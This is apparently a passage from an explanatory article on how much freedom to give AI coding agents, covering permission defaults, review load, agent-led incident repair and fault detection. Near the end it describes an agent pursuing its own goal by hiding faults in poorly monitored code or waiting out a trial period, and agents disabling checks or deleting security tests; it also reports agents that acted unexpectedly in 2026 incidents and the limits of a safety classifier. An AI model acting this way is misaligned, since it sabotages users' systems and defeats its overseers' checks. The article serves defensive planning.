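| Claude Code, auto mode | Edit project files, install packages the project already lists, and push code to the project's branches | Deploy to production, run live database migrations, irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, or merge a pull request that no person has approved |
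| Codex, Auto preset | Edit files and run commands in the project folder | Edit files elsewhere, use the network, or use tools labelled as destructive |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Open pull requests and push changes to them | Start the project's automated workflows |

These defaults mostly reflect how hard an action is to undo and what it can reach. Codex recommends automatic editing in folders under version control and read-only access elsewhere. It also stops the agent from writing to the folder where Git stores its history, which helps keep the agent's edits reversible. However, it recognises a destructive outside tool by its label, so it could miss one that is mislabelled.

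By default, Claude Code is not allowed to merge a pull request that no person has approved, but it can push code straight to the project's default branch unless the project's settings prevent it. If a team deploys from that branch automatically, an unreviewed push can reach users just as a merge would.

The classifier is also a Claude model by default, so it may share some of the agent's mistakes. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". An instruction such as "don't deploy" can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

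GitHub requires approval before Actions workflows run for its Copilot coding agent because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators can remove this requirement so that tests run sooner (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

None of these defaults depends on how quickly the team would notice a fault. A team can add that condition itself, since GitHub lets administrators choose which files Copilot may approve. The online shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to its tax code.

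### Is it better to prevent faults before the merge?

Preventing faults has an advantage over detecting them faster because it also reduces irreversible harm. In the earlier example with ten faults a day, halving the number of faults would cut the daily harm from $7,400 to $3,700, while halving the time to detection would cut it only to $6,200.

But review doesn't catch every fault, and there may not be enough reviewers. paddo cites a June 2026 New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders. 94% rated AI-generated code better than human code at the time of review, yet 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. New Relic sells monitoring software, and the survey collected opinions rather than measured failure rates, but the results fit the idea that some faults in AI-generated code are hard to see in review.

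Formal verification could reduce the need for reviewers. A computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, which can rule out whole types of fault. But the proof can't show that the specification is right. If the shop's specification subtracts discounts after tax when the law requires subtracting them before, a verified program will calculate every discount wrongly. A team could let agents merge more verified changes alone, but would still have to watch for whatever the specification leaves out.

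Others would have a person approve every change, as the kernel's rules require. This makes someone accountable and gives the team a person to contact when a fault appears. It works only if that person has time to read the code. Reviewing 1,000 changes a day at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. Ten reviewers working eight hours each would have less than five minutes per change. If the permission table required review for only 200 of those changes, they would have 24 minutes for each.

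Requiring approval for every change is reasonable for the kernel, where most changes belong in the lower right of the table. On a website with good monitoring, it would take reviewers' attention away from the changes that need it most.

### Should agents also repair the faults they find?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should be the first to respond when something breaks. Tane says companies designed their alarms to limit how often they wake engineers, so they ignore weak signals such as a 3% slowdown in a service. If agents investigated instead, a company could have many more alarms. The agents would repair what they could and call a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already collected. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, also wants agents to look for possible harm before every merge.

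In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents to handle many incidents successfully but worries about the one they can't handle. The agents may try to repair it, make it worse and keep trying. When people finally join, they will have to understand the original fault, what the agents have changed and what the agents are still doing. Hochstein points to the 2026 security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways people would not have expected.

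Simpler automation has already made an incident worse, when rerouted traffic spread Microsoft's email outage of November 2026 to healthy servers.

Both arguments can be right, because agents can shorten the average incident while making the worst ones longer. Suppose a person ends an incident in 60 minutes. An agent succeeds 95% of the time and takes five minutes. When it fails, a person has to take over, and the agent's changes add another five hours:

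**0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (5 + 60 + 300) = 23 minutes on average**

The agent more than halves the average, although one incident in 20 now lasts about six hours. If each failed repair added more than about 17 hours, the average would be longer than without the agent. The calculation also assumes that failed repairs do no lasting damage.

The risk comes mostly from repair, since an agent that can only read logs can't change the system. A team could therefore grant permission step by step:

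| Step | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Read the logs and look for the cause | Alone |
| Switch off a flag or return to a tested version | Alone, but only once per incident |
| Write a new fix | Propose it in a pull request |
| Change stored data or try a second repair | Only after a person approves |

Engineers also need a way to stop all agents at once, so that they don't have to work against them.

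Suresh (2026), in *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production*, describes a similar system at the AI software company LangChain. After each deployment, it looks for regressions, checks whether the new change caused them and has an agent open a pull request with a fix. A team that wants to try Tane's approach can start smaller. Tane suggests letting an agent investigate the noisiest alarm for two weeks and counting how often engineers find something the agent missed. Two weeks may be too short to include the kind of incident that worries Hochstein.

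### Teams may optimise the measure

A team can improve its detection time without making anything safer. It can leave slow cases out of its records, or start timing at the first complaint. Auditing less old code can also improve the figure, because a fault that nobody finds has no detection time.

Thurgood's policy partly addresses this problem. A team must work on reliability if it appears to be within its budget only because errors were mislabelled, and the chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation.

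Another group can also test the monitoring by planting harmless faults. If it plants 50 and the team finds 40 within a day, everyone knows that ten went undetected in that time. The planted faults must resemble real ones, or the test will overstate how well the monitoring works.

Two audits of the same code can help estimate how many real faults remain, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one audit finds 30 faults, another finds 20, and ten are on both lists. The second audit found a third of the first one's faults, so its 20 are probably about a third of the total, which would be 60. Together the audits found 40 different faults, so about 20 remain.

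This works only if the audits are independent. If both use the same AI model, they may find the same easy faults. If 18 faults appear on both lists, the estimated total falls to about 33. The audits found 32, so only one fault seems to remain, even though the code could still contain just as many as before.

### Rare, severe faults may do most of the harm

A long record of small, quickly repaired faults doesn't show that disasters are rare enough. After *n* merges without a disaster, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. A team that has merged 30,000 changes in a month without one can rule out only rates above about one in 10,000. At that team's pace of about 1,000 merges a day, this would still allow a disaster every ten days.

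Error budgets also take effect too late to prevent the first disaster. Google (2018) notes that one outage could use up a month's budget in a day and freeze releases for a month, which may not be acceptable. It recommends that the team at least release much more slowly while it fixes the causes.

The better protection is to limit how much damage a single change can do. Under the permission table, an agent may never take an irreversible action alone, however good its record. Releasing other changes in stages limits the damage they can do. According to paddo, Amazon releases a change to one machine, then to a small region, then to larger ones, and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. Staged release helps only with faults that appear before the last stage.

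### Ordinary detection may miss deliberately hidden faults

An attacker, or an agent pursuing its own goal, could write a fault that causes no visible trouble until someone exploits it. Figures for accidental faults are a poor guide to how long such a fault would go undetected. The attacker or agent could also place the fault in code that the team monitors poorly, or wait until a trial period is over.

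Fast detection should therefore not be a reason to give an agent more freedom in code that controls logins, permissions, encryption or updates. That code belongs in the right-hand column of the permission table, even if the team usually finds accidental faults in it within an hour. A reviewer who didn't take part in the work should read it, and any AI reviewer should use a different model from the author's.

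The agent also shouldn't be able to weaken the systems that detect its faults. Claude Code's classifier blocks some attempts to do this by default, such as disabling a project's automated checks or deleting a test that protects a security feature. Keeping logs and alarms under an account the agent can't use would be a stronger safeguard, because it wouldn't depend on another model's judgement.
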